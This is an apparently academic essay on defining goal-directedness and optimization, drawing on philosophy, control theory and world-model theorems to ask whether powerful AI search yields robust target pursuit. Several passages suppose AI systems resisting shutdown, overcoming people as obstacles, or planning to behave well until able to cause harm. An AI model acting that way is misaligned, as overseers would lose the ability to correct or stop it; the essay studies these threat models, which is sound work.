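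Purposeful behaviour also comes in degrees on this account. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which requires predicting the mouse's path, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Systems that behave purposefully can therefore differ in kind from a clock, which does not, and still differ from each other in degree.

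### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, building on work by Sommerhoff, tried to define goal-directed systems by signs that many different mechanisms could produce. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes the two main signs. *Plasticity* means that a system can reach the same end by different paths and from different starting points. *Persistence* means that it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water faster after a long drink and more slowly after heavy sweating, when the muscles also release more water.

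Unfortunately, a marble in a bowl also has both properties. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone pushes it, it rolls back. Hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. Nagel added a further condition, that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another, but did not make clear which variables. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries one reading after another, along with some repairs, and finds a counterexample to each:

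- Perhaps at least two independent variables must govern the system. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature, satisfies this, as do most real pendulums.
- Perhaps at least two independent forces must restore it to its target. A magnet under a steel pendulum bob supplies a second force.
- Perhaps the restoring forces must also be coordinated. This excludes the magnet, but it excludes the kidneys and muscles too, since each responds only to the water in the blood.
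- Perhaps the system's own structure must bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. A steam engine's governor stops regulating its speed when someone disconnects it. But a marble also stops rolling back when someone shatters the bowl.
- Perhaps the connection between disturbance and correction must be complicated. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from a second pendulum, over an electromagnet that a distant waterfall powers, with a length that depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. It is no more goal-directed than before.

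Bedau concludes that the difference is "fundamentally qualitative", and that adding variables or complications will never make a pendulum goal-directed. On this view, a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl is not pursuing a goal because its return has no value for anything or anyone. If the same marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, even though the marble would move in the same way.

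The failed repairs are good evidence that complexity is the wrong thing to measure, at least for anyone who shares the intuition about pendulums. But value is a poor replacement in a debate about dangerous machines. A machine might keep making paperclips that nobody wanted and overcome every attempt to stop it. If its behaviour benefits nothing, Bedau's criterion would exclude it, as it excludes the marble.

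### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint accepts the marble. In *The ground of optimization*, an *optimizing system* is one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and that keeps evolving towards the same target set despite perturbations along the way. The definition applies to a whole physical system, including whatever does the work and whatever the work is done on. Flint applies it to many examples, including these four:

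| System | Basin of attraction | Target set | What happens after a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball anywhere in the valley | Ball at the bottom | It rolls to the bottom anyway | Yes |
| Satellite in orbit | None | None | It stays in its new orbit | No |
| Growing tree | Any arrangement with a viable seed or tree | Tree at its full size | It regrows, even from a stump | Yes |
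| Capped bottle of water | All the water inside | All the water inside | A molecule placed outside stays outside | No |

The bottle fails because its target set is no smaller than its basin. It keeps water in place but does nothing to bring it there. The tree is Flint's favourite case because it can recover from more damage than any machine can, yet it cannot be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Later in the essay, Flint contradicts the earlier verdict on the satellite by listing an orbiting satellite as an example of a limit cycle, which is a loop that draws nearby paths towards it.

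The most instructive example for the dispute over search is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly moves the guess slightly in the direction that makes (*x*² − 2)² smaller. The second guess is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and the program still ends up at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

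The program recovers only from guesses within a limited basin, although Flint says that it recovers whatever number someone puts in. Overwriting the guess with −1 sends it to −1.41421, which makes the expression just as small but is the wrong root. Overwriting it with 100 gives a next guess of about −3,899, and the guesses then grow without limit because the steps are far too large at that distance. The machine that overcorrects on its way to the lamp fails in the same way.

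This program makes it hard to separate search from robust pursuit entirely, because it searches for a number and also corrects interference with that search. But it corrects only a single number in the computer's memory, and does nothing about a change to its code or a power cut. Some searches don't correct themselves even this much. A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that a program can minimize some functions by working out algebraically where the slope is zero. It then finds the answer in one pass, with no running guess to recover. So a search may or may not withstand interference with its own working, and even if it does, it won't necessarily withstand interference with anything outside.

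Another commenter pointed out that the phrase about perturbations adds nothing to the definition, because a system that is pushed but stays inside the basin still heads for the target, by the definition of a basin. Robustness then depends on how wide the basin is, which is a matter of degree. Flint measures robustness by how many aspects of a system one can disturb, and how severely, before it stops heading for the target. Adding a robot that carries the ball downhill widens the basin in many directions, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since flipping one bit in its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point.

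That last possibility leads to a better answer to the marble example than Bedau's. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a new target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets. The robot is retargetable, but the ball in the valley is not, because altering a few atoms can't make it settle halfway up the slope. A tree falls between the two, since growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all of its cells at once. Retargetability distinguishes the robot from the marble without considering whom either of them benefits. It does not distinguish the robot from the thermostat, because turning the thermostat's dial retargets it.

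Considering whole systems also makes it harder to say which part is optimizing. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it would be odd to conclude that the liver is trying to earn money. Flint thinks the question of which part does the optimizing often has no answer. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* proposes that, in biology, a part that can maintain and reproduce itself only within a larger unit is a poor candidate for having its own goals, though the larger unit may have them. The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's planner and the person who retypes its DNA sequences into an email. Together they may pursue a target robustly, with the person noticing failures and asking for new plans, even if the planner alone does not.

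### Selection and control

Flint's definition separates robust systems from others but does little to describe search. *Selection vs Control* compares search with robust pursuit of a target. Demski's model of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search method that builds an option, evaluates it, tries another, and outputs one after many rounds. It can try any option, and trying one does not make the others better or worse. Only the final output matters. Demski's model of control is a heat-seeking missile. It flies one path, and each turn changes which turns are available next. Whether the path was good can be known for certain only after the flight is over.

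Demski thinks these are "of a very different type" and compares the difference to that between a map and the territory. The heating program, for example, chose a schedule that kept the simulated room at 20 degrees but left the real one at 12 on the night when the wind changed. Judged as a search, the program did excellently, because the comparison is only with other schedules in the simulation. Judging it as a controller means looking at what happened in the real room. More search can improve the schedule's results in the simulation, but it can't fix the simulation's errors.

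The essay then tries to turn the contrast into a definition, without success:

- Selection might be optimization with perfect feedback on every option. But many ordinary search methods work with noisy or approximate scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
- Control might be optimization in which earlier choices affect later ones. But someone choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts faces the same machines on every round, whatever they chose before. Demski still counts this as control, because each pull wins or loses real money.
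- Selection might be optimization in which only the end result matters, and control the sort in which every step does. Demski likes this best, but evolution is plainly a selection process, and each of its trials is a real organism that lives or dies.

Demski also describes how each process can occur inside the other. A chess program is a controller in its game against an opponent, and it picks each move by searching. Conversely, a clever search has to choose which option to test next, and it can't recover the computing time used on a wasted test. In that respect the search is a controller, steering through the space of options. By the end, Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of thing, and admits to being "still somewhat confused".

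These doubts weaken the version of the separate-property view in which every machine is either a searcher or a pursuer, but they do not weaken a more modest version. Even if selection and control are only two ways of looking at a machine, the same machine can be judged differently under each, as the heating program is, and good choices do not guarantee good results.

How people define "optimizer" also affects which machines they will worry about. A well-known paper on AI systems that learn to optimize reserves the word for systems that search internally. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski responds that this excludes anything like a plant, which achieves complicated results in a complicated environment with no explicit target and no search. An AI of that sort could still push hard towards a bad outcome. Demski expects that it would not do so by planning to behave well until it had a chance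 to cause harm, since it makes no plans, though this is a tentative claim about systems that nobody understands well.

### What a thermostat lacks

A thermostat uses a feedback loop to pursue a temperature robustly, and it isn't dangerous. If the separate property is supposed to explain why some AI systems are dangerous, it has to include more than a feedback loop.

A commenter on Flint's essay suggested that agency is optimization plus learning. A ball in a valley reaches its target only in the world with that valley, whereas an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds towards its target without knowing in advance which one it is in. The commenter argued that without the learning requirement, a theory of dangerous optimization would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. *Defining optimization* takes a similar position, counting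 simple attractors such as the ball as optimizers but placing the more interesting cases in a narrower class, agents.

Research on animals offers a way to test for something like this. Okasha describes two criteria, proposed by Dickinson, that separate goal-directed action from habit. The standard test of the first is to teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive to it. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. The second criterion is whether the animal can learn that a different action now produces the food. Dickinson argues that rats meet both. A thermostat arguably meets the first, since turning down its dial stops it from turning on the heat. It fails the second, because after the rewiring described earlier, in which its switch turns on an air conditioner, it keeps cooling a cold room. Okasha considers the second criterion too strict for animals in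 general, but the strictness is useful here because a machine that can discover new connections between its actions and their results is harder to stop by blocking one route.

Learning alone does not make a system dangerous. A thermostat that tested its own wiring every morning could handle both ordinary and rewired houses, but it would still be harmless because it can only affect things through a switch. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines thermostats with more means. A better thermostat might also control the windows. A far more extreme system keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a vast mining empire. The target stays the same across these examples, but the systems use a growing range of means and are increasingly ready to take any opportunity that helps.

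The *utility maximizer*, at the far end of Grace's line, always does whatever it expects to score highest on a fixed measure of how good outcomes are. Perfect maximization takes more computation than any physical machine can do, so every real system with goals, including every person, is at best what Grace calls a *pseudo-agent*. Grace is mainly interested in *weak pseudo-agents*, which make some outcome much more likely while acting even less like maximizers than people do. They may never look for new ways to bring the outcome about or try to make themselves more consistent.

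Grace gives the example of a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen and its hands are by its legs, it raises its hands. The robot could tidy quite reliably, but it would have no tendency to become more single-minded, because none of its rules leads it to think about improving itself. It would probably also not find a strange new way to tidy the house, or cope in circumstances that its rules do not cover.

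How well such a robot could do depends on the task. Suppose a house contains 20 objects, each of which can be in any of ten places. There are 10²⁰ possible arrangements, far too many to write a rule for each. But if the robot can put each object away without regard to the others, 200 rules are enough, one for each object in each place. If the right move for one object depends on where all the others are, those 200 rules are not enough, and the robot has to work out what to do as it goes along. Soares's argument about experiments with too many possible results applies to tasks of this second kind. Weak pseudo-agents are therefore most plausible for work that splits into independent parts, which includes much of the world's work.

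Grace also doubts that buyers would want systems closer to maximizers. Grace observes, anecdotally, that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximizers tend to cause damage that their owners did not intend, buyers have a commercial reason to choose something short of a maximizer. But Grace notes that buyers would still tolerate too much damage when it falls on other people.

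### Naming the target before the test

This view depends on identifying a system's target, but whatever the system did, someone can claim afterwards that it was aiming at that. *Defining optimization* lists this problem among its hard cases and describes it as not serious, but says any good definition should deal with it.

Disturbing the system rules out the crudest way of choosing a target after the fact. Suppose a billiard ball comes to rest at a certain spot after a hard shot, and someone says that the spot was its target. Nudging the ball during the next shot sends it somewhere else. But someone could watch ten disturbed shots, mark the ten places where the ball stopped, and call the marked area the target, so that the ball has reached it ten times out of ten. Fixing the area and then taking ten new shots solves this problem. If the marks cover a tenth of the table and the ball is equally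 likely to stop anywhere, the chance that it stops inside them every time is one in ten billion. A robot that carries the ball to the marked area could easily get it there all ten times.

Even if the target is fixed in advance, someone has to choose it, and that choice affects what counts as a perturbation. A commenter on Flint's essay illustrated this with the satellite. Air resistance slowly drags low satellites down, so if the target is wreckage on the ground, an ordinary satellite is an optimizing system, and the rockets that keep it in orbit are the perturbation. If the target is the orbit, the satellite with its rockets is the optimizing system and air resistance is the perturbation. Both descriptions are correct. A claim of robust pursuit is therefore incomplete until it specifies both a target and a set of perturbations, but once it does, whether the system withstands them is a matter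 of fact.

Well-chosen disturbances can also show which of several targets that normally occur together a system is pursuing. Plankton rise and sink over the course of a day, and they could be pursuing a certain level of light or oxygen, or safety from predators. Okasha discusses an example of Larry Wright's in which experimenters shine artificial light on the water, changing the light without changing the other two. The plankton track the light, although their behaviour evolved because of something that goes along with it, probably avoiding predators.

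Okasha doubts that such tests can settle every case. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up. It never reaches the supposed goal, so the goal can't be inferred from where its behaviour ends. Okasha thinks behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined, and would rather look for an internal state that represents it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the related worry that the usual behavioural measures indicate only how well a formal model of an agent fits a system. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, are more optimistic. They would judge talk of goals by whether it can be tested and leads people to discover new abilities, rather than by how neatly it explains existing results.

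Goal-directed systems may not belong in a single category at all. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis, noting that people once regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed. Okasha points out that learning how a salamander regrows a leg tells a biologist nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Perhaps all such processes share is that they remind people of someone trying to do something.

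If robust pursuit has no common mechanism across cases such as the salmon and the salamander, there may be no general answer to what produces it. Search might reliably lead to one variety and have no connection with another. The question of whether a given AI system would keep pushing towards a given outcome after people tried to stop it would still have an answer.

### Common ground, and targets that change

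Yudkowsky could accept most of this, even though the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* is based on how improbable an outcome is, while Flint's definition is based on robustness. The people and cats in Yudkowsky's examples find food in one environment after another, so they pursue targets robustly by any of the definitions above. Defenders of the view that strong search steers the world already say that people are robust, so this fact does not count against their view. The two sides disagree about what to expect from a strong search that nobody has connected to the world through feedback.

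Nagel's and Flint's definitions describe what a robust system does but don't address where such systems come from. *Selection vs Control* does discuss their origins, and it supports Yudkowsky's view. Effective controllers very often come out of a search, such as evolution or the training of a neural network to control a simulated robot. A person can therefore hold that robust pursuit is a separate property and still expect powerful searches to produce it.

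Flint's definition requires the target to stay the same, but it is less clear that this is necessary. People often don't persist with a target. Okasha notes that when one approach fails, they sometimes try another, but they also change their goals or give up. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo proposes describing an agent's goals as a model of how it wants the world to be, instead of as a utility function, and tentatively suggests that the outermost loop of human decision-making is a control process after all. If goals are models, an agent could presumably revise them as it revises its beliefs about the world. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that in a population of agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open will tend to win out over the rest. That could change which targets are common even if no agent changed its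 own.

Neither essay shows that robust pursuit needs a permanent target. Someone who spent four years getting a degree, despite illness and a change of university, pursued it robustly even if they never think about the subject again. The target only has to last as long as the disturbances in question, which could be minutes for an AI system that people are trying to switch off.

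## What it takes to hit a target when conditions change

The two views first disagree about whether better search produces robustness or whether robustness needs something search may not supply. The answer depends partly on the options the search chooses between, which is easiest to see in an example with few enough options to count.

A voyage has ten legs and succeeds if the ship stays on course for all of them. On each leg, a gust pushes the ship left or right with equal chance, and it stays on course only if the helmsman turns the rudder the opposite way.

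Suppose the owner wants a plan, meaning a list of ten rudder settings fixed before departure. There are 2^10, or 1,024, such lists and as many possible sequences of gusts. Each list suits exactly one sequence, so every list succeeds on one voyage in 1,024. A computer that ranks the lists by their chance of success finds that they all tie, and a faster computer would only find this sooner. Whichever list the computer prints scores zero bits of optimization, because every other list is just as good.

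The rule "steer against the gust you feel" succeeds on every voyage. It is a policy, so it is not one of the 1,024 lists.

Yudkowsky's outcome pump, which resets time until it gets the desired outcome, would succeed with any list of settings. The owner could write down ten settings at random, and the pump would re-run the weather until the gusts suited them. This would take 1,024 attempts on average, and the crew would remember only the last. Without the pump, the chance of success is one in 1,024, so the pump applies 10 bits of optimization.

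### Real outcomes and predicted ones

A planner selects among voyages that its model predicts, rather than among real voyages as the pump does. Suppose the owner has a forecast of ten gusts, and each prediction independently has a 90% chance of being right. A planner can easily find the list that suits the forecast perfectly. At sea, that list works only if all ten predictions are right, which happens on 0.9^10, or about 35%, of voyages. More search can't improve on this, because the planner has already found the list with the best chance.

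This weakens Yudkowsky's argument from the malfunctioning time machine, that a strong enough search will find whichever outputs would lead to more paperclips. When the ship leaves port, there may already be one particular list that will succeed. But a search can't pick it out without information about the gusts, while the time machine can because it has access to the result. The thought experiment therefore starts with a machine that hits its target whatever the weather, and the two sides disagree about whether search provides that ability.

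A better model narrows the gap between a planner and the time machine but is unlikely to close it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind, so he can work out what any sequence of button presses will do. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. Every real planner is in Emmy's position, although a rough model may be good enough for many targets.

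Selecting on real outcomes doesn't provide robustness either if the selection takes place on earlier occasions. Suppose 1,024 ships set out in the same weather, each with a different list, and exactly one stays on course. If the owner reuses the winning list the following week, it has the same one-in-1,024 chance of working as any other. The pump avoids this problem because it re-runs the voyage the owner cares about.

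### Searching for a rule

A defender of the view that strong search steers the world can reply that the owner should search through policies instead. If a policy can respond only to the present gust, and does the same on every leg, there are four to choose from:

- always steer left
- always steer right
- steer with the gust
- steer against the gust

A program that tries all four policies on a few hundred simulated voyages will find that the last one never fails. So a search through four policies finds a robust solution that an exhaustive search through 1,024 lists can't.

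For this to work, the simulator only has to produce both kinds of gust and be right about how the rudder counters them. It doesn't have to predict the weather, so searching for policies can require less of a model than searching for plans. But errors in the model still matter. If the simulator reverses the rudder's effect, "steer with the gust" will perform best in simulation and take the real ship off course on every leg.

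The scoring method also matters. If the program scores each candidate on a single simulated voyage, a list that happens to suit that voyage will do as well as the rule. Adding a voyage with different gusts rules out every list, since no list suits both, but other bad policies can still pass. A policy that can respond to the whole sequence of gusts so far faces 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible situations. It can steer left or right in each, so there are 2^2,046 such policies, and only one is right in every situation. A hundred test voyages cover at most 1,000 of these situations, so at least 2^1,046 policies will pass every test, and all but one of them will steer the wrong way in some untested situation.

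A search that favours simple policies could still pick the right one, because "steer against the gust" is much shorter than a table with 2,046 entries, but a search without that preference would almost certainly pick a policy that fails on some voyages. Search can therefore find a robust policy if it has suitable options and a suitable way of scoring them.

This reply is strong because people do build AI systems by searching through policies. Demski and Garrabrant observe that much practical optimization works by finding something that can itself search for solutions, and that any search over a rich enough space may find one by accident. Yudkowsky's view is therefore more plausible for training a system in many different environments than for running a route planner, however powerful.

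### How much feedback can add

The helmsman who follows the rule succeeds because of information that the owner did not have in port. The physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd worked out how much difference such information can make. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, in bits. A fair coin toss that nobody has seen has 1 bit of entropy, and a result that is certain has none. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that:

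entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without feedback + information gained about the state

The last term is the *mutual information* between the system and the controller, which is the number of bits that the controller's state provides about the system's state. Each bit of this information can therefore improve on the best open-loop control by at most one bit.

Their main example is almost the same as one leg of the voyage. A system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. On the ship, suppose the rudder starts turned left. If the gust pushes right, the ship stays on course (state 0), and if the gust pushes left, it doesn't (state 1). The helmsman can leave the rudder or turn it the other way. A helmsman who can't feel the gust has an even chance of success whether he turns the rudder or leaves it, so the 1 bit of uncertainty remains.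 A helmsman who feels the gust can always keep the ship on course, using 1 bit of information to remove the 1 bit of uncertainty.

The gusts are independent, so the amounts for the ten legs add up. No list removes any of the 10 bits of uncertainty about which legs the ship will stay on course for. The rule removes all 10, so by the bound it needs at least 10 bits of information, and it gets them by sensing one gust on each leg. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also work out what happens if the sensor is sometimes wrong. Applying their result to the ship, with errors that are independent from leg to leg, gives these figures:

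| Chance of reading each gust correctly | Information over ten legs | Chance of staying on course throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.1% |
| 75% | 1.9 bits | 5.6% |
| 90% | 5.3 bits | 35% |
| 99% | 9.2 bits | 90% |
| 100% | 10 bits | 100% |

The 90% row matches the earlier result for a list based on a forecast because the bound depends on how much information the controller has about the gusts, not on when that information arrives. Touchette and Lloyd call control closed-loop whenever the controller's state is correlated with the system's, so a list based on a good forecast is closed-loop by their definition. A planner with enough information beforehand can therefore do without feedback during the voyage.

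Predicting far ahead becomes impractical when small uncertainties grow quickly. Touchette and Lloyd discuss chaotic systems, in which every available action may drive nearby states further apart. They simulated the logistic map, a simple formula that can produce erratic swings. Feedback between steps 50 and 150 held the value close to 0.7355, and the swings returned as soon as the feedback stopped. If uncertainty doubles at every step, predicting 100 steps ahead requires 100 extra bits of information about the starting state, or about 30 more decimal places. A controller that measures as it goes needs only about one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

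However, robustness doesn't always require information. The list-writer gains nothing because either rudder setting is right for one gust and wrong for the other. Towing the ship through a narrow canal might keep it on course in either gust, without anyone sensing the wind. As Touchette and Lloyd note, an action that sends both states to 0 needs no information. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom for the same reason. So if the planner's options include digging a canal, it may find a fixed plan that is robust to gusts.

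The bound also doesn't show whether the controller hits the right target. A helmsman who always steers with the gust removes all the uncertainty too, because the ship is certain to go off course. A controller that has information may still use it badly. A search can help find a good way to use it, and can even reveal that the ship needs a wind sensor, but no amount of computation changes the inequality. Unless the environment corrects errors itself, as a canal or a bowl does, a system that holds its target against unpredictable disturbances has to get information about them from somewhere.

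### Does a good regulator contain a model?

Some researchers have tried to establish what a robust system must contain, as well as what information it must receive. Scott Garrabrant has asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. If it does, anything that pursues targets as flexibly as a person should have parts that predict and choose. A reader put this question to Yudkowsky after the debate with Ngo, but his advice to study the work before the engines that do it did not settle the question. The relevant theorems assume good performance and derive conclusions about the system's internals, so they can't show that search leads to good performance.

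The best-known claim of this sort is the good regulator theorem, from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". What they proved is much weaker. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes entropy must have a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby interpret as a model. But that policy could prescribe the same action in every state, so a helmsman in the canal who never touches the rudder would count as having a model of the wind.

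The theorem does not even cover every good regulator, according to Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. It applies only to those that are not "unnecessarily complex", in Conant and Ashby's phrase. Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement that covers them all, for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The argument runs as follows:

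1. An observer decides which joint states of the agent and its environment count as good.
2. The agent is a good regulator if, among the good states, there is a collection that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.
3. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the states of the environment that can occur alongside it in that collection, and treats the list as what the agent believes.
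4. These beliefs then always change consistently with what the agent senses, as those of a careful reasoner would who sometimes forgets things. They also always imply that the goal is currently met.

So an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment, but the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has only one internal state. Its supposed belief about the door never changes, so there is little reason to take that belief seriously. There is much more reason to attribute beliefs to a detective who rules out suspects as new clues come in.

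On this approach, the observer chooses the agent's boundary, the goal and the interpretation, but the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. This gives only a modest answer to Garrabrant's question, because although robust behaviour can be described in terms of beliefs and goals, a doorstop's behaviour can be too.

### Robustness to many changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low *regret* under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible, and a causal model describes what affects what and how strongly. If the agent is optimal, its model is exact.

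The proof shows how to extract the model by observing when the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent has to choose between treatments A and B. A is better by 7 points after one change to the environment, and B is better by 3 after another. The experimenter tells the agent that the first change will happen with probability *q* and the second otherwise. As *q* rises, an optimal agent switches from B to A when 7*q* = 3(1 − *q*), or *q* = 0.3. The switching point therefore reveals the ratio of the two advantages. Repeating this with other combinations of changes reveals the whole causal structure behind the score, including variables that the agent never observes directly.

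Several assumptions limit how far this applies:

- The agent has to cope with every mixture of "local" changes, meaning those that alter one variable without regard to the others.
- It knows which change has happened. This makes the result stronger, because whatever an agent needs to cope with known changes it also needs for unknown ones.
- The theorem holds for almost all environments, but it can fail in specially balanced ones where some variable has no effect on the expected score.
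- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. This covers a doctor who makes a diagnosis but not a helmsman who steers a ship.

The last assumption matters most here, because pursuing a target robustly usually involves changing the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without it, since they use it mainly to simplify the proof.

### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* covers agents that act on their environment. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. Their agents receive a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then that one". The *depth* of a goal is the number of such steps it contains. If an agent does well enough at every goal up to a certain depth, an experimenter can work out a world model from the agent's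 choices alone.

For example, suppose the ship's rudder sometimes jams, and the experimenter wants to know how often the agent's policy implies that the rudder will work. The experimenter gives the agent the goal of correctly signaling, before it makes 100 attempts to use the rudder, whether the rudder will work on more than *k* of them or on at most *k*. A competent agent will signal "more" when *k* is low and "at most" when *k* is high. If it switches at about 73, its policy contains the information that the rudder works roughly 73% of the time.

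The error in a recovered probability *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

where *n* is the greatest depth of goal that the agent can handle and *δ* is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 if *n* is 101, and about 0.0075 if *n* is 10,001. Competence at longer goals therefore requires a more accurate model.

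The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. The requirement to do well at every goal seems stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and the recovered models were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

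Some agents need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only has to bring about the right *next* state can be optimal even though its behaviour reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. The ship's rule is close to this case. It encodes which rudder setting counters which gust and is completely robust to gusts, yet it contains no estimate of how often they come from the left. So the theorem links world models to competence at many long tasks, and a system can lack that competence and still resist one kind of disturbance very well.

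### What later results add

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. In the first, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see the full state of their environment. The agent's chance of success must now be more than half the best possible chance, because an agent could reach half by tossing a coin to choose between the two signals, and its choices would reveal nothing.

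The extension applies even when every state looks the same to the agent because, as Cifuentes explains, the test goals require only one informed choice, at the start. After that, the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve the goal without ever learning that it has. The result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and it may fail if the agent also has to be quick. Passing such tests therefore takes much less ability than navigating an environment the agent can only partly see.

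*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of tasks, and treats each task as a bet on what will happen after a series of actions. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. An agent that always bets on it wins 80% of the time, and one that always bets against it wins 20% of the time, which is 75% lower. So an agent whose winning rate is at most 3% lower than the best possible can bet against the event at most 4% of the time. When the odds are even, both bets are equally good, so we learn nothing from the agent's choice.

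Nayebi uses this to prove that some tasks require memory. Suppose the helmsman can't feel the gusts but sees a ripple on the water one leg before each gust arrives. Two voyages may look identical when the helmsman has to steer, even though the ripple was on the left in one and on the right in the other. A policy that treats them alike must get at least one wrong, so a good policy has to remember which side the ripple was on. Similarly, if some ships have reversed rudders and the crew can test the rudder only in harbour, a good policy has to remember the result throughout the voyage, a kind of memory that the thermostat in the rewired house lacked.

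These conclusions depend on which tasks the agent has to perform. Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Simple bets show only whether the agent considers an event more or less than 50% likely, so they can't distinguish a belief of 60% from one of 90%. To measure the probability the agent assigns, an experimenter has to offer it choices between a bet on the event and lotteries with various known odds.

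None of this fully answers Garrabrant's question, because the theorems concern the information in an agent's behaviour, not how the agent produces that behaviour. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy their theorem, although no part of it predicts anything. Nobody could build such a table for long goals, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, as Cifuentes notes. A real system has to compress the table, and combining a model with a planner is one good way to do that. This makes an agent-like architecture more plausible for very general systems, but the argument depends on limited resources and is not part of the theorems.

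### A world model is not a fixed goal

Even if a system contains a world model and a planner, we can't infer from this which target it will pursue. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for *any* way of scoring outcomes in the same environment. Similarly, a navigator's knowledge of winds and currents is useful for reaching any port, including one the ship's owner has forbidden.

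Richens and colleagues distinguish goals from world models by comparing three kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a world model. The procedure in their paper infers the world model from a policy and its goals. An experimenter who has only the world model therefore can't infer the goal.

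The agents in their theorem are also quite unlike the paperclip maximizer, because the experimenter gives them one goal after another and they have to do well at each. An agent that ignored its instructions and always pursued the same target would fail most of the tests, so the theorem would not apply to it. A system that passes the tests could be very good at overcoming obstacles to its current goal, possibly including people. The theorem does not address whether it would also resist people who tried to replace that goal.

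## Whether the change is gradual or comes at a threshold

The theorems on world models describe systems that are already competent at many long tasks, so they don't address whether that competence develops gradually or suddenly. Yudkowsky seems to expect a sharp change, even though his view that strong search steers the world by itself might suggest only a difference in degree. Ngo treats goal pursuit as a matter of degree, even though he thinks an AI could understand a great deal while pursuing very little.

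### Dials and deep patterns

In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky talked about "cranking up" an AI, which meant letting it run more steps on more processors. He expected the first truly dangerous AI to have a dial for this. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has one, because its users can let it search deeper, but the language model GPT-3 had none. Many language models now have something similar, because they can reason for longer before they answer.

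So far this is a difference of degree. But Yudkowsky also distinguished deep problem-solving patterns, which carry over to new kinds of problem, from shallow ones, which a system has only memorized. He thought GPT-3 ran on an enormous number of shallow patterns. He thought a system with enough of them, a wide memory and a deep search might prove a famous open conjecture in mathematics, but he did not think these patterns would make it generally intelligent.

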